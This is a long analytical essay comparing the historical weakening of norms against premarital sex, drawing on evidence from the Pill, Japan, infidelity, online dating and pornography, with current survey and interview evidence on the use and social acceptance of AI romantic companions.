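These results don't show that the Pill was unimportant, because the laws mostly determined whether a woman could get it at 18 or had to wait until 21. A small effect may mean only that getting it three years earlier made little difference. Deneault adds that many 18-year-olds probably did not know the rules, since even economists with access to law libraries disagreed about what they were.

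### What comparing states leaves out

Women crossed state lines for the Pill as well as for abortions, though travelling for the Pill was less convenient because they had to go back for new prescriptions. Others got it from a sympathetic doctor before the law changed. Both made Pill use in early and late states more alike, so the studies probably underestimate the Pill's effect.

A nationwide effect is harder to deal with. Goldin and Katz acknowledge that their method probably removes part of the Pill's influence, because it attributes any change that happened everywhere at once to the year rather than to the Pill. This matters especially for social norms, because a student in a late state who could not get the Pill could still read about it in a national magazine and conclude that unmarried women were now having sex. If people everywhere revised their idea of what was normal at about the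 same time, comparing states would show no effect, however large the change.

The studies also measure births, marriages, jobs and degrees, not approval. A fall in shotgun marriages may mean that parents had stopped objecting to premarital sex, or equally that their daughters were ending pregnancies in secret because the parents still objected strongly.

### The 1920s

Comparing different periods and countries is cruder, but it can show whether sexual norms changed where there was no Pill. Sex before marriage was already becoming more common among American women in the 1920s. Alfred Kinsey and his colleagues interviewed thousands of women for *Sexual Behavior in the Human Female* (1953). Among those still single at 25, 14% of the women born before 1900 had had sex, compared with 36% of those born in the following decade. Kinsey's volunteers were not typical Americans, so the exact percentages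 are unreliable, but the gap between the generations is large.

The Pill cannot have caused that change, though better contraception of other kinds may have helped. Couples could also use cars to get away from their parents. Yet the marriage norm lasted for about forty years after behaviour changed. More people were breaking it, but many of these women had slept only with the man they went on to marry, so a wedding could still make the relationship respectable.

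### Japan

Japan did not approve the low-dose Pill for contraception until 1999, almost forty years after the United States approved the original version. Some Japanese women used stronger pills that doctors prescribed for menstrual disorders, but most couples relied on condoms. Abortion had been legal on economic grounds since 1949.

Premarital sex became common anyway. In surveys by the Japanese Association for Sex Education, the share of female university students who had had sex rose from about 11% in 1974 to about 50% in 1999. The broadcaster NHK has surveyed Japanese adults every five years since 1973, and the share who said that a couple should wait until the wedding fell from 58% in the first survey to about a quarter in 1998.

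The Pill was therefore not necessary for the norm to weaken, although young Japanese people may have taken some of their ideas from countries where the Pill had helped to change behaviour. Japan's experience also does not suggest that legal abortion changes attitudes quickly, since most people there still disapproved of premarital sex more than twenty years after abortion became widely available.

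Japan also differed from the United States in how unmarried couples responded to pregnancy. American couples largely stopped treating pregnancy as a reason to marry, and births outside marriage became common. In Japan, such births remained below 2% of all births throughout the 1990s. By 2000, about a quarter of Japanese married couples' first babies had been conceived before the wedding, roughly twice the share in 1980. Most Japanese people had come to accept sex before marriage, but couples expecting a child still nearly always married before the birth.

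## Attitude surveys: sex before marriage, infidelity, online dating and pornography

Since the 1960s, pollsters have asked Americans what they think of sex outside marriage, which comparisons between states could not show. They have also asked about infidelity and pornography, so we can check whether approval rises whenever a behaviour becomes safer or more common.

### How many women had sex before marriage

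The economic model of parents and daughters starts from two figures: 6% of American women had had premarital sex by age 19 in 1900, and 75% had a century later. The later figure is sound. *Reexamining trends in premarital sex in the United States* (Wu, Martin and England, 2018) found that 77% of women born between 1969 and 1978 had had premarital sex by age 20.

The figure for 1900 is much less certain, because nobody was surveying teenagers about sex then. PBS's *Premarital Sex* explains that most figures for the early twentieth century come from interviews with middle-aged and older people decades later. In a 1970 Kinsey Institute survey, 7.6% of women born before 1900 said they had had sex before marriage. That is close to 6%, but only 79 women in the survey were that old, and a woman who was 19 in 1900 would have been 89 when surveyed. NORC, a research organisation at the University of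 Chicago, gives 12% for women and 61% for men born before 1910. The sources agree only that a small minority of women had premarital sex.

The larger dispute is about women who grew up in the 1950s and early 1960s. Finer (2006), in *Trends in premarital sex in the United States, 1954–2003*, used a federal survey of women aged 15 to 44 to calculate that 82% of those born between 1939 and 1948 had had premarital sex by age 30. Finer concluded that almost all Americans had sex before marrying and that this had been roughly true for forty years. If so, the Pill cannot have changed this behaviour much. Wu and colleagues reanalysed the same interviews and estimated the share for the same group of women at 55%.

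They disagree because of how Finer's method treats women who married as virgins. Suppose that out of 100 women, 40 have sex at 18, another 40 marry as virgins at 19, and 10 of the remaining 20 have sex at 22 while still single. Fifty of the 100 have had premarital sex. Finer's method removes the 40 who married as virgins from the calculation when they marry. Half of the remaining 20 had sex at 22, and the method applies that rate to all 60 who were virgins at 19, which gives a total of 70%. In effect, it estimates how many women would have had sex if nobody had been able to marry. When Wu and colleagues used the same method to estimate how many women had married as virgins, they got 87%, so the estimates for women who had premarital sex and women who married as virgins added up to 168%.

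| Women born | Finer, by age 30 | Wu and colleagues, by age 20 | Wu and colleagues, by age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–48 | 82% | 40% | 55% |
| 1949–58 | 91% | 62% | 76% |
| 1959–68 | 92% | 70% | 86% |
| 1969–78 | 94% | 77% | 87% |

The corrected figures show that behaviour changed greatly, but also that about half of the women born around 1940 had already broken the norm against sex before marriage.

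Wu, Martin and England tried to date the change more exactly in an earlier paper, *The Decoupling of Sex and Marriage* (2017). They estimate that the share of women having premarital sex rose by about 2.4 percentage points a year between 1961 and 1973, and they argue that it was already rising this fast in the early 1960s, when few unmarried women could get the Pill. Their own figures suggest that the fast rise began slightly later. Among women born in 1942–43, 51% had had premarital sex by age 25, compared with 55% of those born in 1946–47 and 66% of those born in 1948–49, who turned 19 in 1967 and 1968. Few campus clinics prescribed the Pill to unmarried students in 1967, so the jump to 66% probably also began before most single women could get it.

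Later marriage explains little of the rise in premarital sex, although it gave women more years in which to have it. In Wu and colleagues' model, the share of women having premarital sex rose by 37 percentage points between those born in the late 1930s and those born in the mid-1980s. They calculate that the falling rate of marriage among virgins would by itself have raised the share by only 7 points. Before 1960, premarital sex had become more common even while Americans were marrying younger.

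In the Kinsey Institute survey, about half the women in each generation who had sex before marriage did so only with the man they later married. The share of all women who had slept with someone other than their future husband before marriage rose from about 3% of those born before 1900 to 32% of those born in the 1940s.

All these figures depend on what women were willing and able to tell an interviewer. In 1982, a quarter of the women in the federal survey could give the year they first had sex, or their age at the time, but not the month, and another 6% gave no usable date. The researchers had to guess the missing months, and a wrong guess could misclassify a woman who first had sex shortly before her wedding. Older women had grown up when premarital sex was considered shameful, so they may have been more likely to hide it. If they were, the real rise was smaller than the surveys suggest.

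### Approval of sex before marriage

In 1968, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, and 15% of women had a permissive view of it. By 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%. Approval rose about as fast as practice, so the gap between them did not narrow.

The figures for practice cover only 19-year-olds, but that does not explain the whole gap between practice and approval. In the Kinsey Institute's 1970 survey, women born in the 1940s made up 29% of the women surveyed, and 63% of them had had premarital sex. That 63% amounts to 18% of all the women surveyed, more than the 15% who had approved two years earlier. Including older women raises the share to at least a third.

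Unless opinion had changed very quickly in those two years, many women disapproved of something they had done themselves. Some may have seen sex with a fiancé as a forgivable exception.

Differences in the polls' questions may also explain part of the rise in approval between 1968 and 1983. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count a woman as permissive if she said premarital sex was "not wrong" or "wrong only sometimes". Their attitude data come from the sociologists David Harding and Christopher Jencks, who had combined different national polls. "Wrong only sometimes" is one of four choices in the General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972, so the 1968 figure must come from another poll. If that poll asked only whether premarital sex was wrong, some women who said it was might have chosen "wrong only sometimes" if that had been an option.

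Researchers can compare answers to the same question about premarital sex from 1972 onwards. Downey's *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the General Social Survey, reports that the share of Americans who called premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. Smith and Son (2013), in *Trends in Public Attitudes about Sexual Morality*, counted only "always wrong" answers, which fell from 34% in 1972 to 21% in 2012.

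Downey then asked whether people had changed their minds or younger generations had replaced older ones. The model estimates one effect for each year of birth and another for each year of the survey. Most of the change came from differences between generations. More than 70% of people born in 1900 thought premarital sex was wrong, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s. Once Downey allowed for this, opinion in the population as a whole varied by only about 8 points over the fifty years. Some of that movement was a rise in opposition between 1980 and 2000, when Americans were learning about AIDS and religious conservatives were campaigning for "family values".

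By a rough calculation, generational replacement alone was too slow to explain the rise between 1968 and 1983. Women who had become adults since 1968 made up roughly a third of all adult women in 1983, so nearly every one of them would have had to approve for replacement alone to raise approval from 15% to 45%. Either many older women changed their minds, or the change of question exaggerated the rise. If many older women did change their minds, attitudes first shifted quickly as individuals reconsidered, then much more slowly as younger generations replaced older ones.

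In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who find sex between unmarried people morally acceptable rose from 53% in 2002 to 68% in 2025. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports 65% in May 2026. That drop is small enough to be chance, but others in the same poll were larger. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58% in a year, and acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%. One poll is too little evidence to tell whether the norm against sex outside marriage is recovering. NORC's *What is New About the 2024 GSS Release 3a* also warns that changes in General Social Survey results since 2021 may reflect new ways of interviewing people rather than new opinions.

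*Cohort Changes in the Social Distribution of Tolerant Sexual Attitudes* (2016) tested whether tolerance spread as many new products do, with people of higher social status adopting it first. The results for premarital sex fit that pattern. Yet premarital sex itself, at least in recent times, has been more common among poorer teenagers. In 2002, 70% of teenage girls from the poorest tenth of families had had it, compared with 47% from the richest tenth. The people who made premarital sex respectable may therefore not have been the ones who practised it most. If AI companions follow the same pattern, their reputation will depend less on the heaviest users than on what educated and well-off people say about them.

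### Infidelity

Americans did not become more accepting of sex in general. Most of the figures below come from Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*. The 2002 figure for unmarried sex comes from Gallup's *Current Views on Premarital, Extramarital Sex*.

| Behaviour | Morally acceptable, earlier poll | Morally acceptable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex between unmarried people | 53% (2002) | 68% |
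| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 64% |
| Pornography | 30% (2011) | 35% |
| Polygamy | 7% (2001) | 21% |
| Married people having an affair | 7% (2001) | 8% |

Downey finds the same stability over a longer period in the General Social Survey, where nearly everyone has called extramarital sex wrong for more than fifty years. In 2003, conservatives and liberals differed by 38 points on premarital sex but hardly at all on affairs. Younger adults are now the least accepting of affairs, so the next generation seems unlikely to abandon the norm.

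People went on condemning affairs about as much as before, even though contraception had greatly reduced the risk that an affair would lead to pregnancy. This is hard to explain if that risk was the main reason for sexual norms. Married women could get the Pill years before most single women could. Pregnancy had also been one of the traditional reasons for condemning unfaithful wives. In their 2008 draft, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues quote Samuel Johnson, who worried that a wife's affair could pass a family's farm to another man's child.

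The obvious reason people still disapprove of affairs is that an affair still hurts the husband or wife. Downey suggests that objections based on immediate harm may last longer than objections based on religion or custom. This fits affairs, but such objections may last only as long as the harm does. Premarital sex also did serious harm when it left a young woman with a baby she could not support. Contraception reduced that harm, but no technology has made betrayal less painful.

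In 2001, Americans accepted polygamy no more than they accepted affairs. Acceptance of polygamy has since tripled, while acceptance of affairs has hardly changed. Both involve a married person with more than one partner, but people in a polygamous marriage usually know about each other, whereas an affair usually involves deceit. This suggests that deceit is a large part of what people object to in affairs, though Gallup did not ask respondents for their reasons.

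The sexual revolution therefore narrowed the rule against sex outside marriage to a rule against infidelity. Most Americans came to accept that two single people could sleep together without wronging anyone. If the comparison with AI companions holds, disapproval should fade faster for single users than for married ones, at least where people regard an AI partner as a rival to a spouse.

### Online dating

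People were once embarrassed to admit that they had met a partner through a website, but they became more accepting of online dating even though, unlike the Pill, it did not make pregnancy less likely. The Pew Research Center found that 29% of American internet users in 2005 agreed that people who used online dating sites were desperate, compared with 21% in 2013. Over the same period, the share who thought online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44% to 59%.

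The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and two colleagues found that the share of new heterosexual couples who had met online also rose, from 22% in 2009 to 39% in 2017. By then, meeting online was more common than meeting through friends.

Premarital sex was common well before it was widely approved of, but online dating gained approval early. By 2013, only about one in ten American adults had used a dating site or app, yet most internet users already viewed online dating favorably. They did not need to have tried it themselves, because many knew couples who had met that way. Between 2005 and 2013, the share of Americans who knew someone who had met a spouse or long-term partner online rose from 15% to 29%.

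It also helped that online dating led to a kind of relationship people already valued. Parents might have been uneasy about how their daughter met her boyfriend, but once he came to dinner they could judge him like any other boyfriend. Online dating changed how people found a partner, whereas an AI companion is a new kind of partner, so the acceptance of online dating is probably too optimistic a guide to how norms about AI companions will change.

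### Pornography

Pornography is a better test of whether widespread use leads to approval. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Faith, Less Sex* reports that the share of never-married Americans under 35 who said they viewed it rose from about 40% in the early 1990s to about 50% in the 2000s and almost 60% in 2021. Over the same period, the internet made it cheap, private and easy to find.

Approval of pornography rose and then fell. Gallup found that 30% of adults thought it morally acceptable in 2011, 43% in 2018 and 35% in 2025. In the May 2026 poll, 64% called it morally wrong, according to Zeale's *Gallup* (2026).

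Generational replacement does not seem to be making Americans more accepting of pornography either. Those aged 18 to 34 have become less accepting in the past few years and are now less accepting than middle-aged people, even though many of them grew up with pornography online.

The figures on use and approval come from different surveys of different groups, so they can't show how many users think pornography is wrong. Both may also be inaccurate, since some people hide what they watch and others may tell an interviewer it is wrong because they think they should. Still, if well over half of young single people use pornography and most adults call it wrong, many users must either disapprove of what they do or keep their approval to themselves.

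### Why approval rose in some cases and not others

A falling risk of harm helps to explain why people came to accept premarital sex, but not same-sex relations. Downey reports that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in the thirty years after 1990, and much of this change came from people of all ages changing their minds. A norm can therefore weaken quickly even when the risk of harm has not fallen.

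Widespread use is not enough to make a practice accepted, as pornography shows. Visibility seems to matter more. The number of unmarried American couples living together rose from half a million in 1960 to more than 4.5 million in 2000, so people could see, without asking about anyone's sex life, that the couple next door was unmarried and otherwise ordinary. Gay couples and couples who had met online also became easier to see. Pornography users mostly stayed out of sight, and even when a man admits to watching it, his use involves no partner for others to meet.

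Visibility can't be the whole explanation. Many people know someone who has had an affair, and they usually know because it caused pain. Seeing a behaviour up close probably makes people more tolerant only if it looks harmless or good. With so few cases, the effect of visibility is hard to separate from the effect of having no obvious victim, because most of the behaviours that people came to accept had both features.

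Like pornography, AI companions are easy to use alone and in secret, and they can upset a partner who finds out. But unlike most people who watch pornography, someone with an AI companion may want to talk about it as a relationship. Friends can't get to know the companion as they would a new boyfriend, so they will have to judge from the user's own life. They may stop objecting if the user seems happier and still comes out to see them, but they will probably disapprove more if the user stops answering their calls.

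## Surveys on AI companions: use and approval

Pollsters have asked Americans about sex before marriage for more than fifty years but have only recently begun to ask about AI companions. Estimates of how many people use one range from 4% of American adults to four in five young adults in Britain. Much of this spread comes from what each survey counts, so it helps to separate companionship in general, emotional support, and romance or sex.

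### Teenagers and young adults

In a study published in November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names the social media company Pinterest. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

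In most countries, young people most often gave their AI companionship a medium rating. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warn that they cannot tell whether loneliness led people to use AI this way.

The study shows that most AI companion users have human friends. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI companions, about four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

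Almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI daily for any purpose, compared with about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. A separate Digital Wellness Lab report on teenagers (2026) found that Brazilians were the most frequent and most positive users, while the French were the most sceptical and used AI least. Approval therefore seems to be higher in countries where use is higher, though a comparison at one date can't show which came first.

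Two surveys of American teenagers seem to conflict. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and that over half used one at least a few times a month. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

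Both surveys could be right, because they asked different questions. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, asked about a type of product. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), gives Character.AI, Replika "and similar conversational AI systems" as examples. Pew asked what teenagers used chatbots for. A teenager who tried Character.AI once to talk to a cartoon character would count in the first survey but perhaps not in the second. Only about a third of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey had used companions for social interaction and relationships, including role-playing and practising conversation.

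The British figure probably has the same weakness. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a think tank report that argues for new safeguards, found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had "interacted with" an AI companion. About half of those were regular users, which would be roughly 40% of the age group.

### Adults: 4% or 27%

The most reliable American figures come from Pew, which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew chooses its panel members at random, whereas many online polls rely on people who sign themselves up. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support. Women were slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support, but equally likely to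 use them for companionship.

Three months later, Elon University found that 27% of adult internet users were "AI companion users". The university paid for this survey, the polling firm YouGov carried it out, and *Washington Post* journalists helped write the questions. (The report, *The Rise of AI Companions*, has the same title as the 2025 paper on how chatbot users describe their relationships.)

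Elon's definition explains most of the gap. Elon counted people as companion users if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was to amuse or entertain themselves, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT for funny poems would count. Two-thirds of the companion users had used a chatbot for amusement or entertainment.

Only 20% of the group, which made up 27% of adult internet users, had used AI for companionship when they felt lonely. That is about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The table shows both surveys, with Elon's figures for narrower groups converted to shares of all adult internet users.

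| What counts | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any of seven purposes, including entertainment | Elon | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | Pew | 10% |
| Considering an AI chatbot a friend | Elon | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | Elon | 5% |
| Companionship | Pew | 4% |
| Romantic chat | Elon | 2% |

The Pew and Elon surveys had nearly the same results where their questions closely matched, although Pew's percentages are of all adults and Elon's are of adults who use the internet.

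Pew's 4% may be too low if AI companions include confidants as well as friends. A woman who tells a chatbot about her marriage every night might say she uses it for advice but not for companionship. If people like her count, the share of American adults with an AI companion is probably closer to 10%, though some of them may have asked a chatbot for support only once or twice.

Most of the companion users in Elon's survey were not deeply attached. They preferred conversation with friends and family to conversation with AI by 59% to 11%. About a quarter (24%) said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 36% would not miss it at all.

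### Romance and sex

Estimates of AI romance differ even more. Fike (2026), in *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals*, reports on a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 15% of men and 8% of women had had flirty conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines?* reports that nearly one in five adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner, according to a study by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University. The highest figure is from Vantage Point Counseling, a practice in Dallas, which found that 28% of its respondents had had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot, according to The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’*.

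| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elon | Romantic chat in the past six months | About 2% of adult internet users |
| Talker Research | A flirty conversation | 15% of men, 8% of women |
| Wheatley Institute | Chatting with an AI romantic partner | Nearly 20% of adults |
| Vantage Point | An intimate or romantic relationship | 28% of adults |

Wording alone can't explain these differences. The survey that asked about relationships got the highest figure, even though we would expect more people to admit to a flirty conversation than to a relationship. In the Vantage Point survey, 54% also said they had some kind of relationship with AI, even if only as a colleague or friend. Pew found that just 49% of American adults used chatbots at all, so Vantage Point's respondents can hardly have been typical Americans.

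Young adults seem to use AI companions the most. In the Talker Research survey, 27% of Gen Z adults (those born from the late 1990s onwards) reported having romantic or sexual chats with AI, compared with 2% of baby boomers.

The Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, studied young adults who already had a partner. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI romantic companions affect these relationships. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that 15% of the dating, engaged and married young adults in the study regularly used a chatbot that simulated a committed partner, often in secret. Another 20% to 30% had at least tried one. These figures look high compared with Pew's, even allowing for age, but Pew asked about "companionship", and someone who uses a chatbot for sexual role-play may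 not think of it that way.

### Careless answers and interested sponsors

Polls tend to overestimate rare behaviour, because some people click through the questions without reading them. Suppose 2% of adults have had a romance with an AI, and a poll of 1,000 people includes 50 who answer at random. Then 19 of the 950 careful respondents and about 25 of the 50 careless ones say yes, so the poll's estimate is about 4.4%, more than twice the true figure.

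The same 50 people would barely change the result for a common opinion. If 74% of careful respondents disapproved of something, the poll would show about 73%. Surveys are therefore a better guide to whether most people dislike AI romance than to how many have tried it. Careless answers are probably more common in polls of people who sign up to answer questions for small rewards, since some of them will want to finish quickly.

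Many sponsors also benefit from a large number. A company that sells AI girlfriends wants customers to think that having one is normal, while a group that campaigns against them wants the public to think the problem is urgent. A counselling practice or dating site mainly wants press coverage, which is more likely if the figure is surprising. AI Girlfriend Coach (2026) has published its own survey on whether AI romance is cheating, but there is little reason to rely on it when pollsters with less at stake have asked about the same subject.

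Pew's lower numbers deserve more weight than those of the Institute for Family Studies, because Pew takes no policy positions and draws its sample at random. The Institute wants people to reject AI lovers, but that doesn't make its figures wrong. It used YouGov for its polling and also published results that don't help its case, such as weaker opposition among the poor.

### What people disapprove of

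The Institute for Family Studies figure of 74% includes young Americans who were uncomfortable with AI romance as well as those who thought it unethical. A man may feel uneasy about his brother's AI girlfriend without thinking his brother has done anything wrong, so the share who morally disapprove could be well below 74%.

Only 7% of Gen Z adults in the same research were open to having an AI romantic partner themselves. Adults in general give similar answers. When Verasight (2026) polled 1,000 Americans in May 2026, 88% said they were "not likely at all" to consider AI as a potential romantic partner. But people can reject an AI partner for themselves without condemning others who have one, just as many straight men who would rule out having a boyfriend have no objection to gay couples.

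In an Institute for Family Studies survey of young adults without a partner, those with high incomes were the most opposed to AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Among those with incomes of at least $100,000, 80% were opposed or uncomfortable, compared with 64% of those earning less than $40,000. Tolerance of premarital sex, by contrast, spread from people of higher status, so AI romance may gain acceptance less easily.

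People who were open to AI lovers were also three times as likely to say they were "completely dissatisfied" with life. Unhappy people may be more willing to try an AI companion, so this doesn't show that AI companions make people unhappy. But the finding could reinforce the stereotype that only people whose lives have gone wrong want an AI partner.

Opinion on companionship without romance is less settled. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for loneliness. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 39% said hurt and 19% said help. About four in ten chose neither, and some of them may be undecided. The question was also about harm rather than approval, and someone can think chatbots are bad for lonely people without thinking less of those who use them.

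Gottfried and colleagues found that 72% of chatbot users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% thought they helped and 15% thought they hurt. These figures cover all chatbot users, including people who only ask for recipes, so they are weak evidence about people who use a chatbot as a companion.

Using a chatbot for ordinary purposes doesn't seem to carry much stigma. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, only 3% said fear of being judged was a major reason, and 11% said it was a minor one, while 60% said lack of interest was a major reason. This may help AI companions spread, because a person can have ChatGPT open on a train without anyone guessing what the conversation is about. For the same reason, other people won't learn how common conversations with AI companions are.

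Young people use chatbots the most but are also the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, yet 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, compared with 40% of all adults. The question was about AI in general, which includes its effect on jobs, so the answers are only indirect evidence about companions. Still, as with pornography, young people's pessimism is a reason not to assume that approval will rise as older generations die.

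### Is it cheating?

Whether people consider AI romance cheating depends on what the user does. In the Talker Research survey, 24% of Americans said that flirting with an AI is cheating. VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners—With AI* reports that 61% of single people in a study by the Kinsey Institute and DatingAdvice.com said the same of falling in love with an AI or sexting with one. LADbible's *Only half of adults would consider romantic AI relationships as cheating* reports that about half of adults in a Vantage Point survey considered romantic relationships with AI cheating.

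These surveys used different samples, so the order of the results proves little. But we would expect this order if people judged AI partners much as they judge human ones, since most people would also forgive a spouse sooner for flirting at a party than for falling in love with someone else.

Young adults are stricter about flirting with AI, although they do more of it. Talker Research's *Poll* reports that 36% of Gen Z adults consider it cheating, compared with 24% of all adults. The 27% of Gen Z adults who have had such chats and the 36% who call them cheating could be entirely different people, so the figures don't necessarily show hypocrisy. Some people who flirt with chatbots are also single, so they aren't cheating on anyone. Young Americans are also the least accepting of affairs between humans, so they may just have stricter ideas about fidelity.

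The Kinsey Institute's result covers only single people, who had to imagine how they would feel about a partner's chatbot. People in relationships might judge chatbot use more harshly because they have more to lose, or more leniently because they know their partner and can see how little time the chatbot takes up.

The rule against infidelity can't explain all the opposition to AI romance. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, at least 64% of unpartnered young adults in both the highest and the lowest income groups were opposed or uncomfortable, even though a single person with an AI partner isn't cheating on anyone. These surveys don't show which other objections matter most.

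### No trend yet

No pollster seems to have asked about approval of AI companions in the same wording at two different dates. The General Social Survey has done this for premarital sex, and a similar repeated question about AI companions would be the only direct evidence that the norm is changing.

Differences between surveys can reflect their wording rather than a change in attitudes. In October 2025, YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025) asked 5,484 American adults that question about "an AI chatbot companion", and 81% gave what was presumably the firmest no available. Seven months later, Verasight found that 88% were not at all likely to consider an AI partner. The 7-point difference doesn't show that resistance grew, because the questions differed. YouGov asked what people could *ever* do, which invites them to imagine better technology or a lonelier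 old age, while Verasight asked what they were likely to do if they had the opportunity.

The Wheatley Institute has studied AI romance at least twice. In the earlier study, nearly a third of young men and a quarter of young women had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. The later study covered only young adults in relationships, and 35% to 45% of them had either experimented with AI romance or used it regularly. The two studies' figures therefore describe different groups.

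Pew has better evidence that chatbot use as a whole is rising. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT went from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026. The wording changed here too, from whether people had ever used it to whether they ever use it, but the new question is if anything stricter, so the rise is real. Pew has published figures on use for emotional support and companionship only for 2026. If it repeats those questions, it can show whether companion use is growing, but it would need another question to find out whether people approve.

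Many people expect AI relationships to become more common. In the Talker Research survey, 44% thought people would form genuine emotional relationships with AI in the future. Among Gen Z adults, 23% told the Institute for Family Studies that AI could replace real-life romance, about three times the share who were open to an AI partner themselves.

Such expectations could weaken the norm or strengthen it. A mother who expects AI romance to spread may warn her son against it sooner than one who thinks it will stay rare. To find out which is happening, pollsters would have to ask people how many of their friends they think have an AI companion and how many would mind, then ask again a few years later.

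## Interviews and online communities: how users of AI partners live with disapproval

People usually find out that a friend has an AI partner only if the friend tells them. Researchers can learn little from polls about how users decide whether to tell, so they have interviewed users and read their online posts.

### Who took part

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to label the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum, by content. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same forum, a survey and interviews, mainly to learn how users deal with the companies that run the chatbots.

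Four other studies relied on interviews. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spoke to members of a Chinese-language community. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) spoke to people who had had an AI romance between the ages of 18 and 25. Zhang and Xie (2026) asked users what they felt unsure about in *The fragility of AI companionship*. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) asked what users kept private.

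| Study | Material | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025 | r/MyBoyfriendIsAI |
| Lee and colleagues | 41,867 posts and comments, 43 survey responses, 13 interviews | r/MyBoyfriendIsAI for the posts; Reddit, Discord and TikTok for the rest |
| Pang and colleagues | 30 interviews | Mainly Rednote |
| Ma and colleagues | 17 interviews | Rednote, Reddit and Discord |
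| Chen and Hiniker | 16 interviews, 12 of them followed by a diary | Rednote, Reddit, Discord and direct approaches |
| Zhang and Xie | 25 interviews with people living in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia | Mainly Rednote, also WeChat |

(Discord is a chat service. Rednote and WeChat are Chinese social media platforms.)

Most people in these studies belonged to an online community or had talked publicly about their AI partner, so the studies can't show how common their experiences are or what more private users think. Few had given up their AI partner, although six of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had ended. The studies are also not fully independent, because two used the same forum and all four interview studies recruited on Rednote.

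The percentages from Reddit need particular care because they are shares of posts, not people. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a second AI model label the same posts, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's. The forum also welcomes happy stories, and Reddit let the researchers retrieve only the posts members had ranked highest.

### Falling for a chatbot

None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to find a romantic partner, and only one of the 17 in Ma and colleagues' study had. On Reddit, 10.2% of posts described an unplanned start to the relationship and 6.5% a deliberate one. One woman asked ChatGPT for workout advice, began talking to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually held a wedding ceremony with it. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a married woman in Massachusetts,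 who said her romance with Claude "just kind of happened" after she started out using a chatbot to work out the calories in her dogs' food.

These accounts of falling for a chatbot by accident may well be true, but they also make the people who give them harder to dismiss as desperate. New members of the Reddit forum often stress that they weren't looking for an AI partner, and one also mentioned having a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job.

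Other users became curious after seeing someone else's AI partner and tried one themselves. In early 2024 a Rednote user known as Lisa began posting about her romance with a version of ChatGPT, and her posts drew more than ten million views. Twenty-one of the 30 people in Pang and colleagues' study mentioned her, but the researchers recruited on Rednote, so participants were likely to know of her. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants discovered companion apps through TikTok or YouTube. We can't tell from these studies whether seeing someone else's AI partner makes other people more tolerant.

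### Secrecy and shame

Many users told few people or nobody about their AI companions. One young man in Chen and Hiniker's study thought the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would say he was crazy. Another told his artist friends, who strongly opposed AI, that he didn't use it, and he hated lying to them. A young woman watched videos mocking people who turn to chatbots for comfort, read the comments, and began to wonder whether what she was doing was all right. Another interview study, *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), reports that telling others about an AI companion sometimes had severe consequences.

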